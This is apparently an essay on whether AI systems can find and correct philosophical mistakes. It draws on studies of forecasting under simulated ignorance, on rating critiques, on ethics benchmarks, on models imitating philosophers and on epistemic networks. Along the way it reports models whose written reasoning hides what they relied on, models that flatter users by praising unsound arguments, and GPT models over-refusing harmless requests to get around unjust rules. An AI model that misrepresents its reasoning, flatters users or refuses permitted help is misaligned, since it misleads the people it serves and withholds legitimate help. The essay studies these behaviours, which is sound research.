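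*On Hempel on Hempel* (Lutz 2024) compares Hempel's reasons with his earlier work. Hempel's criticism grew stronger from lecture to lecture. In 1965 he called the view misleading but "not strictly untenable", and by 1971 he said that one of the main problems it addressed rested on a mistake. But Lutz argues that Hempel was often criticising a view he had never held. In 1966, for instance, Hempel complained that correspondence rules seemed to be rules about a theory's language and not part of the theory. He had treated them as part of the theory in his 1958 essay, which he had revised for republication only two years before the complaint.

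Hempel also recommended replacing observation terms with any terms people understood before the theory existed. His 1958 essay had already allowed this. Lutz concludes that in these respects Hempel's new view was the same as his old one.

Lutz offers some guesses about why this happened, without endorsing them. Thomas Kuhn, who joined Hempel at Princeton, may have revived Hempel's early interest in describing how scientists really work, and Hempel may then have argued with a convert's zeal. Or the change may have left him unable to see the old view as he once had. Or he may have noticed that the Received View was losing support and tried to save its content under another name. Lutz adds that the most plausible explanation may be that Lutz has misread Hempel.

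If Lutz is right, the record is misleading as well as incomplete. A model that learned to associate Hempel's stated reasons with a justified change of mind would learn to be persuaded by bad arguments. But Lutz discovered the mismatch mainly by reading what Hempel published, and a model could do that too. Neither Lutz nor a model could learn from those publications what actually changed Hempel's mind.

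Private papers sometimes help. Carnap remembered a sleepless night in January 1931 when a whole theory of language came to him "like a vision" (quoted in *Carnap's ideal of explication and naturalism*, 2012). He wrote the theory down in shorthand and later called the manuscript the first version of his book *The Logical Syntax of Language*. In *Carnap's dream*, Awodey and Carus (2007) found that the manuscript looks nothing like the book on the surface. They think his insight that night was to reject the theory of meaning in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and study languages from the outside, as Hilbert, Gödel and Tarski studied formal systems in mathematics.

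Carnap only later reached his principle of tolerance, that people are free to choose whatever form of language suits their purposes. The principle matters for the history of positivism because it fits his later decision to offer the verification principle as a proposal. Someone who had only Carnap's recollection could easily think the principle of tolerance was part of his original idea. The manuscript shows that it came afterwards, but few philosophers leave such detailed notes, and even Carnap's don't explain why the original idea came to him that night.

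### If philosophy is one science among others

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks that philosophy is much less unusual than Dai supposes. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, summarises his view. Williamson says that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. The sciences differ from one another as much as philosophy differs from any of them, so theoretical physics might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. Philosophers of knowledge study knowledge itself, not the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds. He also thinks that philosophers make progress through thousands of small contributions, not a few visionary leaps.

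Williamson usually defends this view by taking alleged differences between philosophy and the sciences one at a time. He argues that each one either rests on a misdescription of philosophy or the sciences, or is minor.

According to the post, if we can build AIs that automate the natural and formal sciences, we can also build AIs that automate philosophy, because the methods overlap so much. And if philosophical progress consists of small steps, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once. The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but isn't confident, and wanted to share Williamson's side.

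The work of Berlin, Church and Hempel on the verification principle supports Williamson's point about small steps. But two subjects can use similar methods and still differ in how often someone catches a mistake. A theoretical physicist and a metaphysician may both spend the day building arguments, but an experimenter may later prove the physicist wrong.

A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), who was building a company, took this point much further. The commenter thought that people reason badly about abstract matters without regular feedback from reality, and expected to clear up more philosophical confusion by running the company than by just thinking hard. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would help with and who had done it before. The commenter mentioned gains in practical decision-making and self-knowledge, but no philosophical problem that anyone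 had solved this way. Vitalism would have been a better example, since people learned something from Buchner's yeast juice that they had not learned from Driesch's reasoning.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), gives a different reason for optimism. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for philosophy, yet they became intelligent enough to discover that logical positivism is false. AI developers can aim directly at philosophical ability, and they can plausibly reproduce whatever lets humans know such things. Carlsmith is similarly optimistic about the abilities of advanced AIs.

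The argument gives some reason to think a machine could be good at philosophy, but not that it could become good at it by learning from text, since humans didn't acquire their intelligence that way. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts that careful reflection might only make an AI's beliefs more consistent. If the AI started from the wrong assumptions, it could remain wrong.

### Is there a formal model of philosophy?

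Dai argues against Williamson that we have formal models of mathematics and science, however imperfect, but nothing remotely like them for philosophy. For mathematics, Dai has in mind logic and set theory, which define exactly what counts as a proof and what mathematicians can assume. If philosophy is just another science, Dai argues, we need to know why we understand it so much less well.

For science, the model is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives a program that is n bits long a weight of

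2^(−n).

It then predicts the next observation by a weighted vote. If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit the data, the simpler 10-bit program gets 2³ = 8 times the weight. No real computer can carry out the whole calculation, but the method makes precise the idea that we should prefer simple theories that fit the evidence.

The challenge is strong in mathematics, because the formal model has had practical results there. Logicians wrote down exact rules of proof, which allowed programmers to write Lean, a program that checks proofs. Philosophers have no comparable rules for deciding which premises to accept.

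The case of science is weaker. Solomonoff induction doesn't specify which experiment a chemist should run or which new concept to try, and Buchner worked without it. Williamson could therefore reply that Dai is comparing philosophy as people practise it with an idealised picture of science, and that nobody has a formal model of what chemists do either. I expect this reply to succeed against the demand for a formal model. But the difference in feedback remains, because chemists can find out that they are wrong without a theory of how chemistry works. An AI that learned the methods of both subjects could have the same trouble that people have in noticing their philosophical mistakes.

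### Reading the answer first

We can't settle this by testing whether current models can find the errors in old philosophical arguments, because their training data already includes the corrections. A model that produces Church's proof, for example, may only be repeating it.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything written after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. They told the models to use only information from before 1 January 2023. For 201 of the questions, the outcome was known before any of the models' training data ended, so the models had probably read the answer. The other 276 were resolved too late for any of the models to have read the outcome.

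They scored each forecast by (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups of questions. It removed only 48% of their advantage on the questions whose answers they had probably seen.

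The older questions might have been easier. To check, Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last three months of 2024, which fell within the training period of DeepSeek-V3.2 but not of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions neither could have seen. This comparison involves only two models, but it suggests the advantage came from what a model had read.

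The problem wasn't visible in the models' written reasoning. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, about 98% of it didn't refer to anything after the cutoff date. Models trained to reason at length made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger remaining advantage, 0.097 compared with 0.067. So a model could argue convincingly against Ayer's definition without mentioning Church and still be relying on its knowledge that the definition failed.

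The instruction worked worst on politics, where it removed only a third of the advantage, compared with 91% for business. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily covered events are harder for a model to set aside. If that also holds for philosophy, the fall of positivism is a particularly bad test, because philosophers have written about it for decades. Removing every mention of Church wouldn't be enough either, because most philosophers today discuss metaphysics without first defending its legitimacy, and a model could learn from this alone that the ban on metaphysics had failed.

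The date on which a model's knowledge ends is uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that companies publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model saw nothing later. The real cutoff can be a few months after the stated one, so the release date is a safer limit. This doesn't matter for Church's 1949 objection, which every current model could have read about. To test whether a model could have found that objection on its own, researchers would need one that had seen only earlier text. Alternatively, they could test a current model on an error that people discover after its release.

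## How well do current models judge philosophical arguments?

To find the mistake in a theory, a model has to produce an objection and recognise that it is a good one. Recognising good objections is easier to test, because researchers can collect objections, ask experts to rate them, and check whether a model's ratings match the experts'.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, with 951 critiques of 442 short texts, which they call positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. Many of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, spending roughly 5 to 15 minutes on each short example.

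The project assumes that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how much an objection damages a particular argument for it. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several measures. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. Raters also judge whether the critique's claims are correct, whether it is clear, how much of it is irrelevant ("dead weight"), and whether it sticks to a single issue, and then give it an overall score.

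For example, one position defends approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it lets voters be honest without having to think strategically. According to one critique, voters often do have to think strategically. In its example, Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose but fears that B might beat A, then according to the critique she should vote only for A. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique, gave this one 0.67 for strength but only 0.5 for centrality, since the position lists other advantages too. The product is about 0.34, and her overall score was 0.35.

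A critique that only appeals to authority, such as by saying that most philosophers reject dualism, scores 0 for strength. A model therefore can't do well just by knowing which views are popular.

The researchers score models in two ways. The first uses pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model puts a pair in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between Cooper's overall scores. The loss is 0.02 for reversing critiques that she scored 0.45 and 0.43, and 1 for reversing a perfect critique and a worthless one. For a tie, the loss is half the difference. The researchers average these losses within each position and then across positions.

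The second measure compares the ratings directly. If Cooper gave the critique at least 0.5 for clarity, then

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

where each term stands for the size of the difference between her rating and the model's. For less clear critiques, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight.

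### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that no set of purely factual claims implies a claim about what someone ought to do. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample to this "is/ought gap":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are factual, since one is a report of a belief and the other is a claim that certain beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

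The experts were right. The first premise contains the word "ought", but it only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and she could believe it even if Bertie had no such duty. A better critique in the dataset, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, attacks the second premise. The argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. A defender could still answer that the second premise doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything until we know what she believes, but this wouldn't make the first critique correct.

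Opus 4 wrote that the first premise was "grammatically descriptive", then wrote that the premise smuggled in a moral claim and called this "a well-known fallacy". Cooper and colleagues describe the mistake as typical of models that reach a conclusion without much thought. The reply also suggests that Opus 4 may have matched the critique to the common complaint that someone has smuggled an "ought" into the premises, without checking whether the complaint applied. We can't be sure, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Giving models worked examples made them reason more carefully and avoid some of these mistakes.

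### Better models, but not much help from "thinking"

On the ranking measure, guessing gives an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080, followed closely by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Older models such as GPT-4o (0.146) and GPT-3.5 (0.158) did much worse. Among each company's models, newer and larger ones were generally better. The overall ranking shows no sign that training a capable model to please users spoils its judgement, a concern raised in the paper.

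They also compared ten models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model trained to reason at length does so before answering. Thinking reduced the loss in six cases, increased it in three and made no difference in one, and most of the changes were small. All the models had instructions to think step by step, so the comparison tests the effect of the extra training, not of reasoning in general. Their best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the benefits don't carry over. But GPT-5 and o3-pro are reasoning models, and the comparison doesn't include versions of them without that training, so it may understate the benefit.

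### How far do the experts agree?

We could learn little from a model's errors if experts disagreed with one another as much as models disagreed with them. On the second measure, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on the 209 critiques they both rated. GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. Two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, at 0.151 and 0.159. So in 2025 the best model was worse than an expert at predicting another expert's ratings, though not hugely.

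For a closer examination of 52 critiques, four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the average final rating by 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they differed by 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

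Some of this agreement is automatic, because each person's final ratings are part of the average. Cooper's ratings provide better evidence. She reviewed most of them before she saw anyone else's, and this reduced their distance from the eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. Her own careful thought moved her ratings in the same direction as the group's discussion did, which suggests that the ratings measure more than personal taste.

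Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only active interference by others can. The critique was that this position makes someone whose government removed their legs at birth less free than someone born without legs, which is unintuitive. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Such clashes of intuition were less common than different readings of the same text.

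The dataset has some serious limits. Cooper's judgement is the main standard, and other experts might rate differently. The long critiques that the team wrote are almost always strong and have a recognisable style, while those by models are disproportionately weak, so a judge could score well by noticing who wrote what. The team also deliberately added critiques that the best models had wrongly praised or disagreed about, which made the test harder for those models. The newest model in the rankings is GPT-5, from August 2025. The trend suggests that later models would do better, but the paper doesn't test them.

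### Are models good at ethics?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, is more impressed by current models. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he distinguishes local competence, reasoning well about one case, from global competence, making coherent judgements across many cases. He thinks local competence on written cases is "either solved or solvable".

Much of the evidence comes from a re-examination of *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 human-written scoring criteria, such as whether an answer identifies everyone the decision affects. Strong models satisfied only about 60–75% of the weighted criteria. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) point out that the philosophers who wrote the criteria had a different task from the models, which wrote ordinary moral analyses. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write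 criteria for 100 of the scenarios, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had listed.

But lists by four much smaller models covered between 81% and 86%. When they had to write a moral analysis, these models scored only 54–58%, compared with 68–72% for the three large ones. Even weak models can evidently list relevant considerations. A philosopher who wants to correct a mistake also has to see which consideration matters most, and the lists don't measure that.

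Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too demanding. Some combined several requirements, and others favoured one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria it judged too specific, and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score rose from 71% to 89%. The complaint seems fair, but the new criteria barely separate strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89%, one point below Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody asked philosophers to write analyses for comparison, so we don't know what a good human score would be on either version.

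Lazar doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers. In this approach, a good answer is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. This standard suits an assistant that serves people with different moral views. But it is a poor test of whether a model could correct a moral mistake its whole society shared, because the correct answer might fall outside the acceptable range.

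Lazar considers global competence the frontier. With Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, he tested it using 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of a statement that vary the amount of something good or bad. One ladder might run from saving one life to saving many. When asked directly, models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had models choose between each version and a fixed alternative 20 times. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as it gets better. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while a base model, trained only to predict text, scored 10%.

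Some of the remaining incoherence may be noise. When a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, the win rate over 20 trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which could easily reverse the order of two neighbouring steps. The experiment also doesn't show whether models would fix a conflict once they detected it, as reflective equilibrium requires.

In other work with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, Lazar asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, in cases where helping would harm no one. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. Grok helped with almost everything, including many harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar attributes these results to the models' training, not a lack of ability. If so, a model might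 be able to recognize what is wrong with an accepted principle and still defer to it.

### Finding the fault that matters

Broader tests also find that models can judge arguments to some extent. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compared twelve models with human raters on the logic, rhetoric and dialectical quality of arguments. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had an average correlation of 0.47 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two smaller models tended to prefer whichever argument came second.

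*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) examined reviews that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote of machine-learning papers. More than half of the weaknesses listed by the newest GPT and Claude models came from the appendix, where authors usually put supporting details. The figure was about 28% for human reviews written after such models came out, and some of those reviewers probably used AI. These criticisms may all be correct, and a serious flaw can be in an appendix. But a reviewer who lists many small faults may distract readers from the one that undermines the paper. Hempel's survey of the verification principle was valuable because he attacked the idea the whole project depended on.

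Philosophers have less systematic evidence about whole essays. In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed doctoral supervisor. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. The article shows that Claude can draft publishable philosophy under close supervision, but not that it can tell on its own when a draft has gone wrong. The post about the article had attracted more than 340 comments by late September, and many of the commenters were either furious or delighted (Svensson 2026, *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*). Lazar, one of the journal's associate editors, has since announced a ban on such articles (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored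 Content*).

Strohmaier (2026) writes in *AI for Philosophy* that other journals receive many AI-generated papers "of dubious quality", but still expects AI systems to drive much of philosophy eventually. Bad submissions are weak evidence about what models can do, because anyone can send in a first draft from any model.

Philosophers' opinions of AI have also changed as they have become more familiar with it. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and asked them to rate anonymised answers to philosophical questions. The scholars increasingly accepted that AI was formally competent, but they also narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standard because AI was meeting it, or they may have learned from good examples of formal competence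 that something else was missing.

Better evidence may come from the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which asked entrants for original essays generated mainly by AI and a report on how they produced each one. The judges include Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce results at the end of January.

### Why mathematics is different

AI's skill at mathematics can be shown without a panel of judges. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems, and that the average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz complained that the manuscripts were so badly written that people needed AI help to read them, but said there was a lot to learn from them. Mathematicians can tolerate bad writing because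 a program can check a proof before anyone has explained it clearly, as it could with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Philosophers, however, have to understand an argument before they can decide whether to accept its premises.

In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Cooper and colleagues' results on thinking modes fit this description. But their ranking also shows models getting better at judging arguments, so the gap could be growing even as models improve at both kinds of task.

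Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are trying to bring the checking into philosophy with Pensatura, a system they are developing that proposes arguments and objections and records what each conclusion depends on. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) reports a working prototype that uses Lean to check arguments once they are in formal language. This should catch invalid steps, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute about Aunt Dahlia, where both sides agreed that the argument was valid and disagreed about what the second premise meant.

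### Which mistakes can models already correct?

Models seem most capable of the kind of correction that Church made. If someone proposed a precise new definition of meaningfulness today, a model that can solve open mathematical problems would have a good chance of finding a logical flaw in it, and others could check the result. Formal philosophy of this kind is similar to mathematics, since Church's correction was a logical proof.

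Models can also produce counterexamples, but those in philosophy are less reliable. A mathematical counterexample either satisfies the stated conditions or doesn't, while in philosophy someone has to decide whether the case really conflicts with the theory. Most philosophers think the stopped clock conflicts with the simple account of knowledge, whereas Aunt Dahlia's beliefs only seem to bridge the is/ought gap. Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote a correct objection and then explained it in a way that showed they hadn't understood it, so a human reader may be supplying the insight in such cases.

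The best models of 2025 could usually tell very good objections from very bad ones when someone else provided them. That could already help a philosopher sort through hundreds of possible criticisms. It helps less with objections that sound standard but fail, or with unfamiliar objections that are correct, and the unfamiliar ones matter more for overturning an accepted view.

None of these studies tests whether a model would give up a research programme it had pursued for years, as Hempel did. Hempel was responding to a long series of failures, and a rater who scores one critique at a time can't observe that kind of response. The studies also don't test whether a model can develop a rival theory good enough to replace the one it criticises, as representational theorists did with the sense-data theory. Lazar's ladders reveal conflicts among a model's judgements, but they don't give the model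 a chance to find those conflicts and revise its judgements.

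## Would AI philosophers disagree enough to correct one another?

One model can catch another's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake itself. Human philosophers have usually had critics who started from different assumptions. Even panpsychism kept a few defenders in the mid-twentieth century, and if everyone had dropped it at once, the field might have taken longer to reconsider it. If AI systems come to do much of philosophy's work, thousands of copies of a few models could replace this mixture of people.

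### How a group can agree too soon

Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems better. They learn nothing about the new one by using the old one, so if all four go back to the old one, they will never find out whether the new one is better.

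Researchers A, B, C and D at first put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so only C and D try it. If it really is better, both could still get a disappointing result. That result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each of them would multiply the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. D starts with odds of 0.66/0.34 ≈ 1.94.

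- If D learns of both results, the odds fall to 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46.
- If D knows only one result, the odds fall to 1.94 × 2/3 ≈ 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56.

When all four share everything, they end up at 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

If D never hears about C's result, D keeps trying the new treatment. If D then gets two good results, each counting as much for the treatment as a bad one counts against it, D's confidence in the treatment rises to about 0.74. If D then tells C everything, the two good results cancel the two bad ones, so C's confidence returns to 0.51 and C starts trying the treatment again. One more bad result would have stopped D too, so not hearing from C only makes it possible, not certain, that D will find evidence in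 the treatment's favor.

Zollman also simulated groups of various sizes, with 10,000 runs for each. Agents in a circle, who heard only from their two neighbours, found the better option more often than agents who all heard from one another, but took much longer. In groups of six where only one agent was still testing the new option, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable arrangement to abandon that option in the next round.

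Isolation helps here because single results can mislead. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a game for AI agents that doesn't have this problem, because one try reveals an option's value to everyone who sees the result. An agent can take a safe reward of 10, or give up 8 to try an unknown option. If that option is worth 24, the agent gains 16 overall. Hiding the result would help nobody. Church's proof was similar, since one person could find it and everyone else could check it.

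### When does isolation help?

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) objects that Zollman's result holds only when the better option is hard to identify. In his simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. They kept ten agents, each making 1,000 trials a round, and raised the new option's success rate. At 51%, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above it had no advantage.

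Larger groups also had less need to limit communication. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12% of runs, and the circle found it in every run. But the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the connected group do better than the circle in this model, but they think there are better remedies than hiding good data. Agents could be more stubborn, keep testing both options, or demand more evidence before they settle. Agents could also take breaks from sharing. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer that intermittent communication can work better than constant contact because it gives people time to explore independently. But Wu and O'Connor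 (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that anything that preserves diversity, as all these remedies do, can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

Philosophers often find it hard to tell which of two theories is better, so they may be in the range where these effects matter. But the model doesn't fit philosophy closely. Its agents can always run another trial, and enough trials will reveal the truth, whereas repeating an old argument adds no new data and can't show whether the argument is sound. The safest lesson to take from the model is the more general one that a group needs its members to hold different opinions for a while, which Rosenstock and colleagues found in all the models they discuss.

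Copies of a single model may not meet this condition even at the start. If all four researchers had begun at 0.49, nobody would have tried the new treatment, and limiting their communication would have made no difference.

### Models playing philosophers

One way to get different opinions from a single model is to ask it to play different people. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had models answer the 100 questions of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey as 277 real philosophers. Each prompt described one philosopher's university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. The study used seven models, counting one that is a retrained copy of another.

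The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), in steps of 0.25. For each question, they calculated the variance, the average squared distance from the mean answer.

| Who answered | Average variance per question | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 30% |
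| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 0.028 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 51% |

The humans' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as the models'. The humans' variance of 0.062 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25, or one full step on the scale, compared with about 0.16 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied the most of any model, but on ten questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

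The models also exaggerated how far specialists agree. They correctly predicted that most philosophers of religion are theists. But GPT-5.1 also predicted that philosophers of biology would favour the biological view of personal identity, roughly that you survive as long as the same living organism does. The correlation between the specialism and the view was 0.93 in its predictions, whereas the 2020 survey found no significant link. Four of the models predicted a gap between these specialists and other philosophers, averaging 43 percentage points. The gap in the human sample was 11 points, but that figure is unreliable because the sample included fewer than five such specialists.

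In another case the models exaggerated a real tendency. The 2020 survey found that specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but in the models' simulated answers the gap was 69 points. Someone who used simulated specialists to look for objections might therefore miss disagreements within a specialism. Hempel's criticism of the positivists, for example, came from inside their own movement.

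Shi and Haupt tried to fix these problems by retraining Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used 3,434 real answers from 226 philosophers as the preferred answers and paired each with its opposite as the rejected one.

The retrained model improved in one respect, as its overall pattern of strong and weak correlations between answers to different questions came closer to the human pattern. Human physicalists, for example, tend to be atheists. A standard measure of the difference between the two patterns fell by 60%. But the model still often linked the wrong questions, and the variance of its answers fell from 0.042 to 0.028. On 15 questions, it now gave every philosopher the same answer. This was one small model and one way of building the pairs, so other kinds of preference training might do better.

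The comparison with humans has some weaknesses. On average, each philosopher had answered only 19 of the 100 questions. If people mostly answer questions on which they have strong views, the missing answers would have been milder and the true human variance would be lower. The researchers also set the models to always give their most probable answer. If a model correctly estimates that 60% of philosophers with a certain profile accept a view and 40% reject it, it will answer "accept" for all of them, and the 40% will disappear from the results. The study's findings may therefore partly reflect how the researchers queried the models.

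An older experiment found a similar pattern. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo play 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, who had rated 30 statements about scientific realism from 0 to 100. The model's mean rating of a statement differed from the humans' by 8 to 9 points on average, and by more than 20 on a few. The model's ratings also varied less, with standard deviations 12 to 15 points smaller on average. People's ratings often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the model's clustered around a middle value.

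Both studies test imitation, so they provide little evidence about the answers models would give when not imitating anyone. They do suggest that asking one model to imitate many philosophers is a poor substitute for asking the philosophers themselves.

### What models say for themselves

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave several models the 2020 survey without asking them to answer as anyone else. He reports in *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* that they "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". This surprised him because companies present models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models favoured vegetarianism and veganism more than philosophers did, and their views resembled those common among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good.

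An informal 2026 survey gave several models the same questionnaire five times each. The models accepted in every run that we can know some things independently of experience, as do about three quarters of philosophers. They also accepted in 90% of their answers that there is a hard problem of consciousness, compared with 62% of philosophers. Both views may be right, but a philosopher who wanted to challenge either one would get little support from these models.

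The most detailed study is *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026). Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen asked eight models from six laboratories 42 questions, ten times each, on topics such as human nature, truth and the source of morality. The questions covered 119 possible positions in all. On about half of these, the models agreed completely, meaning that either every model endorsed the position every time or no model ever did.

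That figure is hard to interpret because nobody has comparable results for people. It also counts positions that every model rejected, and some of those may be unpopular with people too. A second questionnaire, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, allows a comparison because 5,171 adults had taken it. The models' scores were closer together than the people's and, on average, lower on all four scales.

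The models did disagree about some big questions, including whether morality has a source beyond the human world. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both from Chinese companies, endorsed collectivism. So models disagree on some questions that philosophers care about, but probably less than philosophers do.

### Agreeing with the user

A model's answers may also depend on who is asking. Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, partly because they may change under pressure in a conversation. If a model repeats a utilitarian's arguments to the utilitarian and a Kantian's to the Kantian, its answers will vary a lot across users, but neither user will hear an objection.

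Suppose a user's argument has a 50% chance of being sound. A model praises 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, and criticizes the rest. Its praise multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability to only 60%. Its criticism multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers the probability to 20%. If the model praised everything, its praise would not change the probability. These figures are invented, but they show why a user should give more weight to an agreeable model's criticism than to its praise.

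Models from different laboratories differ in how much they defer to users. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, in which Benedict Brady gave models 100 ethical dilemmas, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data. OpenAI's GPT-5 models relied heavily on what the user wanted and showed little independent ethical reflection. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when the instructions told it to focus on duties or on outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a moral rule. But a model that refuses a request may still drop a sound objection when a user pushes back, which the benchmark doesn't test.

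A short prompt can shift a model's stated views. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the single sentence "You are a philosopher" moved models towards the view that reality is fundamentally spiritual. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and compassion shifted more than half of the 119 positions studied. Neither prompt gave the models evidence about the questions.

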